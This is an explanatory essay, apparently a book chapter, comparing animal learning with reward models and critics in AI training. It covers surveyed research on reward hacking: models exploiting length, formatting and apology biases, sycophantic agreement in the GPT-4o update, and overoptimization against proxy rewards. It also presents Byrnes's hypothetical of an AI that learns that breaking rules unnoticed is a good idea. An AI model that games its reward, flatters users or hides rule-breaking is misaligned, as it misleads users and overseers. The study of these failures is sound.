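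In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the relocated coin in 59.13% of levels. A program that just moved right and jumped at random got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage may only reflect its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also examined the critic separately from the policy, comparing its value estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. The critic had learned to assign high value to the end wall, which was a good predictor of reward in training.

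The critic had learned to assign high value to the end wall instead of the coin, but the policy had learned to move right. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the critic gave its highest estimates just before the agent reached it. An agent that followed those estimates would have stopped there or come back. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. Correcting a learned evaluator may therefore not be enough to correct the behavior it has trained.

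The policy may not have ignored the coin entirely, because the researchers estimated that it would have missed the coin somewhat more often if the coin had been invisible.

Langosco and colleagues found that agents did far better when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. A few exceptions can have a large effect because they produce large prediction errors. If a critic predicts 10 at the wall and gets nothing, its error is −10, whereas an ordinary level that ends as predicted barely changes its predictions.

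The reward function in CoinRun was correct throughout, so further training with the coins in different places could correct both the critic and the policy. If a reward model made the same kind of mistake, more training against that model wouldn't correct it, because the reward itself would be wrong.

### Length, agreement, formatting and apologies

A reward model can learn to reward any feature that is more common in the preferred answers. In the lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, Lambert calls length the most rewarded surface feature. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal and colleagues (2023) trained language models with a reward based only on length. This reproduced most of the improvement they had obtained with ordinary reward models.

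Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, tested models on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a language model judges answers against those of a reference model. After they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model against a reward model with one common method, its answers were 47% longer. Its win rate rose 10.6 percentage points, from 15.8% to 26.4%, but only 5.9 points, from 15.5% to 21.4%, when corrected for length. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with GRPO, answers grew by 17%, and the win rate rose 10.0 points before the correction and 6.6 after it. So between a third and nearly half of the apparent improvement depended on length. However, the correction removes the judge's bias toward longer answers, so it measures the reward model's bias only indirectly.

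Agreement with the user is harder to measure because it depends on what the user believes. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2 on questions in which the user stated a common misconception. It scored a well-written answer that agreed with the user above a brief truthful correction 95% of the time. A truthful answer that also explained the mistake usually scored above the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

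A bias of this kind reached the public in April 2025 through an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model, which OpenAI withdrew three days later. The updated model validated almost anything users told it, including one user's belief that they were a god and a prophet. According to Lambert, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it outweighed the main rewards. Offline tests looked good, and users in trials preferred the new version. Some expert testers thought it "felt off", but no test before release measured sycophancy.

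*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang et al., 2024) found that biased examples making up less than 1% of the training data could give a reward model a marked preference for a format. Human voters can have such preferences too. Meta entered a special version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in a public ranking based on users' votes, and its long, enthusiastic answers full of emojis took it to second place. The version Meta released was later ranked far lower.

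In the oddest example, Huang and colleagues describe a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy kept exploiting this pattern until training collapsed. They present this as an illustration and give no measurements, so it shows that such a correlate can ruin a training run but not how often this happens.

Annotators actually prefer some of these features, so evaluators don't pick them up by accident. Lambert notes that average users prefer longer, more complete answers, which they find more thorough and trustworthy. A reward model that favors length may therefore be predicting its annotators correctly. If so, more comparisons from the same annotators would confirm the bias, though they could remove a bias that came from a small or unlucky sample.

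### Which defenses carry over

Cue competition has a close counterpart in reward models, because all the features of an answer contribute to one score. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, each update is proportional to 1 − P, where P is again the predicted probability of the annotator's choice. If length already gives the better answer a 2-point lead, 1 − P is only 0.12, compared with 0.50 if the scores were equal. Length would then partly block correctness, because the model would at first learn to detect correctness about a quarter as fast. This competition requires no added mechanism, but it can favor the wrong feature, as it can in rats.

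The same arithmetic explains why *data balancing* can work. When the shorter answer is better, the longer answer's 2-point lead makes P only 0.12, and the update is about seven times larger than when the longer answer is better. Developers can add such comparisons or give them more weight, much as Langosco and colleagues moved a few coins. Balancing goes further than relative validity did for Wagner's animals, which had to learn from whatever combinations the experimenter gave them. But if longer answers are better in some cases, an even split also removes useful information.

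*Causal augmentation* adds comparisons that separate a feature, such as length, from quality. Huang and colleagues cite a method by Liu and colleagues that sorts preferences by whether they depend on the prompt. It then enlarges the reward model's training data by pairing good answers with answers written for other prompts. Those can be just as long and well formatted, so the reward model has to learn whether an answer fits the question. This should help less against flattery, and the added pairs might even reward agreement, because an answer to a different question rarely agrees with the user's opinion.

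If a reward model gives an unearned 0.5 points for every extra 100 words, developers can simply apply a penalty of 0.5 points per 100 words. This removes the average bias, but an answer that needs 400 extra words also loses 2 points, even if it earned them with useful content. A method called ODIN instead trains separate outputs for length and quality, then discards the length output before training the policy. Public benchmarks such as AlpacaEval and WildBench have also added length corrections.

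The rat's bias toward blaming illness on taste has only a weak counterpart in these methods. ODIN comes closest among learned evaluators because it is designed to keep one known feature out of the reward. A program that checks only the final number in a math solution is more strictly limited, since it can't reward tone or length, but it doesn't learn. Evolution could build in the link between taste and illness because bad food has made animals sick for a very long time. Developers have no equally stable list of the features that make an open-ended answer good, so they mostly exclude features that have already caused trouble. A length penalty, for example, would not have addressed the apologies. Huang and colleagues instead propose updating the reward model while the policy trains.

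## How learned evaluators judge situations that no innate signal ever labelled

People have strong feelings about whether to become a lawyer, whether a law is just and how much a stranger on another continent matters, although no innate circuit can judge these things the way it can judge whether risotto tastes good. If these feelings come from learned evaluators, predictors trained on tastes, touches and faces are judging things far outside their training. A new situation might get its rating because it resembles a familiar one, because a chain of associations connects it to something innately good or bad, or because the person can work out what it would lead to. Animal experiments give evidence for each of these mechanisms.

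### Similarity and peak shift

In 1956 Norman Guttman and Harry Kalish published an experiment in which pigeons earned food by pecking at a patch of light. One group was trained with a yellowish-green light of 550 nanometers. When these birds later saw other colors, they pecked most at 550 nanometers and less at colors further from it. Psychologists call a plot of such responses a *generalization gradient*. *Odour generalisation and detection dog training* describes the usual gradient as a bell curve centered on the trained stimulus. An animal that generalizes more has a wider curve.

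Three years later, Hanson also gave pigeons food for pecking at 550 nanometers, but he added a slightly longer wavelength that never brought food. These birds pecked most at about 540 nanometers, a color that had never brought them food. This effect is called *peak shift*, which Livesey and McLaren (2009) describe as a widely and consistently reported result in animal learning.

The standard explanation, from the psychologist Kenneth Spence, uses two overlapping bell curves. Food at 550 produces a curve of excitation around that color, and the lack of food at, say, 560 produces a curve of inhibition around that one. The bird's response is the difference between them. If both curves have a standard deviation of 15 nanometers, the response to a color x is

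N(x) = e^(−(x − 550)²/450) − 0.8e^(−(x − 560)²/450)

The height of 0.8 is just enough inhibition to stop the bird from pecking at 560.

| Wavelength (nanometers) | Excitation | Inhibition | Net response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 530 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| 540 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| 550 (food) | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 560 (no food) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 570 | 0.41 | 0.64 | −0.23 |

The net response is highest at about 542 nanometers, where it is a third higher than at 550. The excitation curve is almost flat near its peak, where the inhibition curve is steep. Moving a little away from 560 therefore reduces excitation very little and inhibition a lot.

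If this explanation is right, the effects of unrewarded stimuli on both sides of the rewarded one should cancel out and leave the peak where it was. *When time matters* makes this point and cites an experiment in which people showed no shift under those conditions. The curves are only an approximation, though. In *Olfactory experience shapes the evaluation of odour similarity in ants*, researchers fitted them to the responses of ants that had learned to tell odors apart, and the sum of the two curves only partly explained the results.

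People can extrapolate further than the bell curves allow. Livesey and McLaren's participants showed a shifted peak early in testing, but later their responses kept rising toward the end of the scale. The change was related to whether participants had been able to say how the training stimuli differed, which suggests that they began by judging similarity and then found a rule. Under a rule like "the greener, the better", the greenest possible stimulus gets the highest rating, however little it resembles the training stimuli.

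Unlike wavelengths, situations such as job offers and laws can't be ordered along a single dimension. In Byrnes's circuit, the predictor's inputs include concepts that the rest of the brain has learned, so how similar two situations are to the predictor depends on those concepts. Jumping a queue and cheating on taxes look nothing alike, but a person who sees both as unfair may react to them in the same way. Peak shift could happen here too. A person who has worked for a kind boss and a harsh one might most want to work for a boss who is kinder than any they have met.

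### Chains of association

Association is a more likely explanation than similarity for why people value money, since money is nothing like food or warmth. Pavlov paired a light with food until his dogs salivated at the light. He then paired a tone with the light, and the dogs began to salivate at the tone too. According to *Higher-Order Conditioning*, Pavlov called these second-order responses "in most cases very weak", but later researchers found them in experiments with food, unpleasant stimuli and sexual rewards.

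TD learning predicts that the effect will be weak when no food follows the new pairings, because the light loses value while the tone is gaining it. Suppose the light starts at 1 and the tone at 0, with a learning rate of 0.2 and no discounting. Over the first four pairings, the tone's value rises to 0.20, 0.32, 0.38 and 0.41. By then the light's value has fallen to 0.41 too, so the fifth pairing adds nothing and later ones lower the tone's value. Something like money keeps a strong value only if it keeps leading to things that are rewarding in themselves, as it usually does.

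A value acquired this way can also outlast its source. *Understanding Associative Learning Through Higher-Order Conditioning* describes an experiment in which animals first learned to fear one cue and then a second cue that came before it. The researchers then presented the first cue repeatedly without a shock until the fear of it faded, but the animals remained afraid of the second cue. A stored value would persist like this, because a TD learner updates a cue's value only when it encounters that cue again. Similarly, a student who wanted a prestigious career because it would please their parents might still want it long after they stop caring what their parents think. According to the review, animals can learn something different if the cues are similar or if the experimenter changes how they are presented.

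### Inference through a world model

Animals can also respond to a cue that never had a chance to acquire a stored value. In *sensory preconditioning*, an animal learns that two neutral cues go together before either is linked to reward. In *Orbitofrontal neurons signal sensory associations underlying model-based inference*, Sadacca, Wied and colleagues (2018) played pairs of ten-second sounds to 21 hungry rats. Sound A always came before B, and C before D. The rats then learned that B meant food and D didn't. When they finally heard A and C without any food, they spent more time at the food cup during A than during C. The difference was modest (p = 0.044), but earlier experiments had found it too.

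A critic that only stores values can't account for this. When the rats heard A followed by B, B was still worth 0, so there was no prediction error and A's value stayed at 0. Nothing of value followed A later, either. The rats seem to have combined the facts that A leads to B and that B leads to food.

This inference appears to depend on the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. Jones, Esber and colleagues (2012), in *Orbitofrontal cortex supports behavior and learning using inferred but not cached values*, silenced it during the final test. The rats lost their extra response to A but responded to B as usual. In the experiment by Costa and colleagues, normal rats also responded more to A than to C, whereas rats with the region silenced responded to both equally. *Targeted Stimulation of an Orbitofrontal Network Disrupts Decisions* reports that magnetic stimulation aimed at this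 network similarly impaired people's behavior when they had to infer an outcome, but not when they had experienced it.

The orbitofrontal cortex seems to store facts about the world as well as values. Sadacca and colleagues recorded 266 neurons there before the rats received any food in the task. A neuron's response to A strongly predicted its response to B (a correlation of 0.74) but only weakly predicted its response to D (0.23). Hart, Sharpe and colleagues (2020), in *Responding to preconditioned cues is devaluation sensitive and requires orbitofrontal cortex*, found that silencing the region while rats learned the pairs also prevented the later inference. In normal rats, the rats' response to A changed when the food lost value, so A seems to have brought that particular food to mind, much as the lever did for the rats in the salt experiment.

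*How common is a common error term?* sets out another possible explanation. When B came with food, it might have reminded the rats of A, and A could have become linked to food too. The rats would then have had a stored value for A before the test. Both processes probably occur under some conditions, but two results favor inference at the time of the test in experiments like these. Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex during the test removed the response to A but not the response to B, which had a stored value. And if B stops predicting food after training, the response to A also weakens, unlike the response to the second-order cue above.

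Inference reduces how much the evaluator itself has to generalize. If the world model turns sound A into a thought of food, the evaluator can rate that thought without having learned a value for A. A person choosing a career can likewise imagine the early mornings, the colleagues' faces and a parent's approval, and the predictors can react to each. A person judging whether a law is just might picture an innocent prisoner. The judgment then depends on what the person happens to imagine, so two people with identical predictors could still disagree about a law.

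### Reward models on unfamiliar inputs

A reward model has to judge unfamiliar text whenever a user asks for something new or the policy starts to write differently. Even small changes to the text can make it less accurate. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites a test in which a reward model picked the preferred answer 72.3% of the time on text like its training data. Its accuracy was 70.29% when the researchers translated the prompts into other languages and 65.69% when they replaced some words in the answers at random. Guessing gives 50%, so the random words removed almost a third of the model's advantage over chance, though they may also have spoiled some of the good answers. In *reWordBench* (2025), reward models of different types and sizes lost a lot of accuracy even after natural changes such as paraphrasing, and many did worse than chance after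 more adversarial ones.

Reward models are less accurate when the prompts or preferences are new. *RewardBench 2* (Malik and colleagues, 2025) replaced an older benchmark with one built largely on new human-written prompts, and reward models scored about 20 points lower on average. The researchers also designed it to be more challenging, so the unfamiliar prompts explain only part of the drop. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) pairs each prompt with four answers in different styles and adapts the prompts to express different users' preferences. The best of 24 reward models chose the right answer only 49.27% of the time.

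Testing a reward model on held-out data from its training source can miss failures on data from elsewhere. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained large reward models on the judgments of smaller ones, then tested them on preference data from other sources with the same broad aim, such as helpfulness. Models that did well on held-out data from their own source often transferred poorly. The researchers suspected that training had shifted the models' internal representations toward features of one dataset, so they added a penalty for moving away from the original representations. In one case, the penalty raised the large model's lead over its small teacher on unfamiliar data from 0.60 to 4.41 percentage points. In another, the large model still scored 2.61 points below its teacher.

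How a reward model extrapolates depends partly on its base language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma differed in the values they favored. The difference persisted when the researchers controlled for the source and amount of preference data.

In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) further trained a strong Llama-based reward model on 1,000 pairs of medical answers, with the harmful answer marked as the better one. Before this training, the model never scored the harmful answer higher in 799 test pairs from eight areas of advice. Afterward it did so in 55% of pairs on relationships, 86% on careers, 97% on legal advice and 100% on home safety, none of which had been part of the new training. A control model trained to score politer medical answers higher favored the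 harmful answer in only 9.5% of all test pairs.

A natural explanation is that the reward model already represented harmful advice in much the same way in every area, so when training changed how it scored harmful medical advice, its scores for other harmful advice changed too. This is generalization by similarity, based on a shared concept instead of a similar wavelength. However, on broader questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, the medically trained version rarely preferred the harmful answer. A standard benchmark would hardly have revealed the problem. The model's overall score on RewardBench 2 fell only from 83.8 to 78.5, still higher than that of another strong reward model that Puri and Prakash had not modified.

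### Why policy training magnifies these errors

If a reward model is wrong only about very unusual answers, it might seem safe to ignore the problem. Policy training makes those answers less unusual. With the KL penalty from RLHF, the policy that maximizes the penalized reward gives each answer x a probability proportional to

π_ref(x) × e^(r(x)/β)

Here π_ref(x) is the answer's probability before training, r(x) is its score and β is the strength of the penalty. The score is in an exponent, so an answer with a mistakenly high score can become many times more common.

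Suppose 99% of a model's answers are ordinary, with a true reward of 0 and a score of 0. The other 1% are strange, with a true reward of −1 and a score of 2. The reward model's average error is only 0.03. If β is 1, training multiplies the odds of a strange answer by e², or about 7.4, and strange answers make up 7% of the output. If β is 0.25, training multiplies the odds by e⁸, or about 3,000, and strange answers make up 97%. If the reward model had instead scored the strange answers 3 points too low, the error would have done no harm, because training would have almost eliminated them.

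Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, analyzed this process mathematically. They used a *single-index model*, in which an input has many features but the true reward depends on only one weighted combination of them. A small neural network first has to discover that combination and then learn how the reward varies along it. They showed that a small average error on ordinary data doesn't guarantee a good policy. The relevant error, E, is the reward model's error on examples weighted by e^(reward/β), which counts high-reward examples most. The reward that the policy loses because of imperfect learning is at most

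(2/β) × M × D × E

M is the largest magnitude of the true reward in the region considered. D is larger when the weighted examples poorly cover the answers the policy will later produce. A smaller β lets the policy optimize reward more strongly, but it also raises this limit, directly through 2/β and usually through D and E. Answers that score far above the usual output are rare in the training data, so the reward model scores them largely by extrapolation, and the exponential gives them the most weight.

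Developers could try to fix this by weighting the reward model's training toward high-reward examples, but in practice they would have to choose the weights with an existing reward model that has its own errors. Higuchi and colleagues found that such a model can concentrate training on a narrow region that it overrates, which leaves a smaller range of safe values for β. Their results are upper limits for an idealized problem, so they explain the direction of the effect but not its size in a chatbot.

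*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that prompts unlike the reward model's training data often made training unstable or caused it to collapse, although larger reward models were more robust. The developers used only prompts from the reward model's own dataset and left out math prompts, which had lowered accuracy on a mathematics competition by 2%.

Extrapolation sometimes works. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small language model with a judge that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. Over 100 training steps and 25,600 answers, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the model's true accuracy. The run was short and the questions had an answer key, so the result provides little evidence about judging tone, tact or fairness.

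### Compassion for aliens nobody will ever see

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes uses a thought experiment to ask why people care about beings they'll never meet. An all-powerful being called Omega offers him a button that would save 100,000 people from HIV but put a speck of dust in the eye of an intelligent alien, so far away that nothing about it could ever reach him. He presses it, and Omega returns every day with a worse deal. By day 10, the button would vaporize a planet of billions of happy aliens in exchange for a small bubble tea for his spouse. He refuses, even though nobody would ever know if he pressed it.

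Byrnes compares this with an AI in a laboratory whose reward depends only on what others can observe. The AI breaks a small rule without getting caught and benefits, so it learns that breaking rules unnoticed is a good idea and then tries something worse. Why doesn't the first press of Omega's button start the same process in a person?

His answer is that thinking about the aliens' suffering is itself unpleasant and produces a negative reward as real as the one from stubbing a toe. The reward comes from a predictor that recognizes the presence of other people. Like the upstream predictor of unseen spiders, it learns only while hardwired cues, such as faces, voices and touch, are present. A person therefore learns compassion from people who are present and doesn't unlearn it when they leave. The aliens may have no faces and talk by gurgling, but the thought of their suffering is similar enough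 to activate the predictor.

A commenter on the post argues that culture and explicit reasoning contribute much more to these judgments. They point out that for most of history almost nobody objected to slavery, although many people saw slaves suffer every day, and that few people today object to eating meat. In the commenter's view, concern for all beings everywhere came from philosophies such as utilitarianism, which earlier societies would have found very strange. The commenter thinks people reached such ideas by reasoning, then absorbed them so thoroughly that they now feel them.

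Byrnes replied that he wanted to explain how compassion is possible. He thinks indifference needs no explanation, since people are indifferent to most things, such as whether a tree has an odd or even number of leaves. He also thinks every moral movement draws on some innate force, such as compassion, spite or a sense of justice, which would explain why nobody campaigns about leaf counts. In his view, people absorb culture because their innate drives make them want to, especially from people they admire. When another commenter suggested that at least 1–5% of people would keep pressing the button, Byrnes agreed that he was showing only that kindness is possible, not how common it is.

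The history of slavery is a serious problem for any account in which faces and voices are enough to produce compassion. The slaves were physically present, so the hardwired cues were there and the predictor should have been active and learning. The commenter overstates the case, since the slaves themselves objected, but many slaveholders lived comfortably with what they saw. Innate reactions have changed far less over the past few centuries than opinions about slavery, so culture must largely determine who receives compassion. The thought experiment can't settle the matter, because Byrnes grew up in a culture that condemns killing innocent strangers, and his refusal could come from innate compassion, that upbringing or both.

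But the cultural explanation still needs a source of motivation. Hearing an argument that slaves suffer as their owners do changes what a person believes, and Byrnes's mechanism offers a reason the person might then care. His leaf example is weaker support than it looks, since a movement about leaf counts would also die out because it would be useless. Some cultures do teach people to care about rules that seem almost as arbitrary, such as not mixing wool and linen in a garment, perhaps by attaching them to the desire for approval. Most plausibly, innate drives supply the feeling, while culture and reasoning can direct it toward almost anything, or away from people in plain sight.

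The commenter is hopeful about AI because, if moral progress comes mostly from culture, an AI could learn it from text. The commenter would rather be ruled by something with the morals of Anthropic's Claude Opus than by a randomly chosen human. Byrnes agrees that today's language models are basically fine. He credits this mainly to their imitation of human writing, but expects later systems to rely much less on imitation.

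### Whether "flourishing" extrapolates

In 2023 Byrnes made a proposal much like Herd's, to find the concept of "human flourishing" inside a brain-like AI and make it strongly desirable. He has since become more pessimistic about this. A concept is a loose set of associations, and in a new situation some of them can apply while others don't. For example, talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith is helpful in some senses of the word but not in others. A powerful AI would face much stranger cases, some created by technology it had invented.

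A person in this position would think about the case from different angles, notice how each felt, and eventually reach a view. Byrnes doesn't know what an AI without those feelings would do. It might form a preference almost at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also replace the confused concept with new ones that start out neutral, and so become indifferent to what it once wanted.

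He thinks this danger is easy to overlook because of how people use words like "flourishing". The word largely means "good". When someone asks whether an unfamiliar way of life counts as flourishing, they imagine it and check whether it seems good to them. The concept appears to extrapolate very well only because the person consults their own innate reactions each time. An AI could learn every association of the word and still have no such reactions to consult.

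One objection is that language models already give sensible answers about bizarre futures. Byrnes responded that these cases aren't really unfamiliar to the models, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. He contrasted them with today's world, which would have been truly unfamiliar to an ancient Egyptian. A commenter replied that an Egyptian might be appalled at how badly we worship Ra, and that it isn't clear that humans extrapolate their values well either. The commenter also thought an AI could consult moral intuitions learned from text much as people consult their instincts. Byrnes conceded that he might have been thinking about this "kinda wrong".

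Byrnes's argument is strongest against a plan that attaches value to a concept once and then stops learning. It is weaker against a system that has learned from millions of human judgments, because those judgments record the reactions that the system lacks. A reward model learns from such judgments, but paraphrasing can still cause errors in its scores, and 1,000 bad examples about medicine can reverse its scores for legal advice. Some researchers hope to avoid the problem by finding a concept so precise that it would keep its meaning in any future. Byrnes doesn't consider this hopeless, but he knows of no such concept that would also be safe for a powerful AI to pursue single-mindedly and useful for protecting society from other AIs.

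## What happens when an agent optimizes against a learned evaluator

Ordinary noise in an evaluator's scores can mislead an agent that picks whatever scores highest, even if the evaluator has learned no accidental correlates and never has to score anything unfamiliar.

### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose a diner is choosing between two equally good restaurants. The diner's estimate of each is off by one point and is as likely to be too high as too low. In three of the four equally likely combinations of errors, at least one estimate is too high, so the diner picks an overrated restaurant. In the fourth, both estimates are too low, so the diner picks an underrated one. The estimate for the chosen restaurant is therefore too high by an average of (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5 points, even though each estimate has an average error of zero.

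The overestimate grows with the number of options. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the higher of two estimates is too high by 0.56 standard deviations on average, and the highest of ten by 1.54. An independent estimate of the chosen option would have an average error of zero, so the bias comes entirely from using the same estimates both to choose an option and to predict its value.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, which describes decision makers who rank alternatives by estimated value and are then disappointed by the one they choose. The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, because the choice then depends more on true value and less on error. Their 2007 *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* gives figures for three options, measured in standard deviations of the error. On average, the chosen option's estimate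 is 0.85 too high if the options are equally good, 0.54 if their true values are one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 if they are three apart.

A disappointing choice can still be a good one. Suppose an agent considers ten plans whose true values have a standard deviation of 1, and its errors have a standard deviation of 1 as well. The best score will average 2.18. When true values and errors both average zero and are normal and independent, the expected true value is

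score × Var(true value) / [Var(true value) + Var(error)]

which is half the score, or 1.09. The agent gets half of what it expected, but a random plan would have given it 0. If it considers 1,000 plans, the winner's true value averages about 2.29, so more search still helps. Smith and Winkler's remedy is a Bayesian adjustment of the estimates, which in this case means halving every score. That makes the agent's expectations accurate without changing its choice.

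An agent that picks the option with the highest score can choose badly when some estimates are noisier than others. If one plan is certainly worth 1, and a thousand others are worth 0 but have errors with a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking of the thousand will score about 3.2, so the agent will almost always choose a worthless plan. *Regret Minimization with Noisy Observations* (2022) finds that picking the highest score can do arbitrarily worse than the best possible rule, even when the noise is unbiased. Its alternative adjusts each score according to how noisy the measurement is. An agent can do that only if it knows where its evaluator is unreliable, and learned evaluators are often least reliable about the unusual options that a wide search turns up.

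### Measuring the decline with a gold reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the founding study of how optimizing a language model against a learned reward model affects the true quality of its answers. Having people judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so the study used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in their place. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned from 90,000 of those labels. The researchers then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked its gold score.

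They optimized in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks its favorite, which leaves the policy's weights alone. The other method was PPO, in most runs without the usual KL penalty. In both cases they measured how far the answers had moved from the original policy's by d, the square root of the KL divergence. The gold score, counted from a starting point of 0, followed these formulas:

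- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α sets how much early optimization helps, and β sets how quickly the benefit fades. The gold score rises and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising.

With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.4 in both formulas, the best-of-n curve peaks where α = 2βd, at d = 1.25, with a gold score of 0.625. The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so this peak corresponds to picking the best of about 12 answers. At d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers, the answer with the highest proxy score is no better than one picked at random. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1, at d ≈ 4.48, with a gold score of 1.79. A small improvement in β has a large effect. Lowering β to 0.3 moves the best-of-n peak from 1.25 to 1.67 and the reinforcement learning peak from 4.48 to 10.3.

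The higher peak for reinforcement learning comes from giving both formulas the same coefficients, so it isn't a reason to prefer that method. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the answers and to make them worse. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores instead, the results were much more alike. A policy can also change in ways unrelated to the reward, or change only slightly but in a way that affects it. The distance d is therefore useful for following one method over time but poor for comparing different methods.

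Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then successfully used it to predict results up to n = 60,000, which is a fairly strict test. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, and they don't think it holds there.

Gao and colleagues think the decline came mainly from the proxy's mistakes on answers unlike its training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for instance, the proxy would keep rewarding length long after it stopped helping. Independent noise like that in the ten-plan example can't explain the decline, because it only slows improvement. Gao and colleagues treat both effects as forms of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

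Larger proxies did better. For reinforcement learning, α stayed about the same while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. More data also helped, but only after about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. The similar peak is surprising because a more capable policy might be expected to find the proxy's weaknesses sooner. This comparison involved only two policies, though, and Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may not hold for systems capable of deliberately manipulating the evaluator.

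The gold model is also only a stand-in for human preferences. If it scores flattery highly and the proxy learns to do the same, that counts as success in the experiment. The measured decline therefore leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want.

### What later studies revised

The rise and fall doesn't depend on having a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found a similar curve for methods that train the policy directly on human preferences. Gao and colleagues treated log n − (n − 1)/n as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n, but *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites later proofs that it is an upper bound. Some of Gao and colleagues' best-of-n policies may therefore have moved less from the initial policy than the formula implies.

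Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one, and it comes straight from the mathematics of picking a winner. Suppose that the true rewards of all possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M answers and gives no information about the rest. Only a fraction p of those answers will suit any particular prompt, so the most the data can do is help the policy pick the best of about 2pM answers. The best of N normal draws exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 log N). A limit K on the KL divergence restricts the policy in a similar way, to roughly the best of e^K answers. Together these give

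gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Because of the logarithm, adding data raises the data limit slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a 500-fold increase, raises it by 37%, from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. The formula also implies that the amount of optimization, K, should grow in line with log(pM), because a smaller K leaves information unused and a larger one goes beyond what the data can support.

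Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The peak gold score closely followed the square root of log M, even when a third of the labels were randomly reversed. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fit about as well (explaining 99.0% of the variation, compared with 99.2% for the square root), but the square root fit better in tests on the larger proxies with noise-free labels. The researchers only selected or reweighted answers from an unchanged policy, so the rule still needs testing with policy training and human judges.

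With too much optimization, the gain levels off in the theory but falls in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The theory's evaluator gives an average score to answers it has no information about, so optimization doesn't push the policy toward them. Real reward models extrapolate instead, and they give some unfamiliar answers very high scores.

### Critics that overestimate

A critic can produce the same bias without any help from a reward model. In *Q-learning*, a common form of TD learning, the critic estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. Its learning target is

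r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over all the actions available in the next state. That maximum is a choice among noisy estimates, so on average it is too high. The critic then learns from it, which passes the excess back to the previous state.

Suppose that every action is worth 0, each state offers ten actions, the discount factor is 0.9, and each estimate has a fresh error with a standard deviation of 1. In the last state, the highest estimate averages 1.54. One step earlier, the estimates center on 0.9 × 1.54 = 1.39, and the highest averages 2.92. Two steps earlier, the highest averages 4.17, and over a long chain it approaches 15.4, even though the true value is still 0.

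van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, showed that this can happen whatever the source of the errors, even if they cancel out exactly across the actions. If every value were too high by the same amount, the agent would still choose the right action. In practice the excess differs between actions and can change which one looks best. They tested DeepMind's DQN, a neural network that learned to play Atari games by Q-learning, and found that it was sometimes vastly overoptimistic. In some games, its scores dropped just as the overestimation began.

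*Double Q-learning* reduces overestimation by training two critics on different experiences. One picks the best action and the other estimates its value. If their errors are independent, the second critic is no more likely to overestimate the chosen action than any other. Van Hasselt and colleagues approximated this with little extra computation by using an older copy of the same network as the second critic, which reduced the overestimation and raised scores in several games. But a copy shares many of the original's errors. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) trained two critics that shared most of one network but had separate outputs and learned from different batches of experience. This reduced overestimation further, and the agent beat van Hasselt's method on 47 of 57 Atari games.

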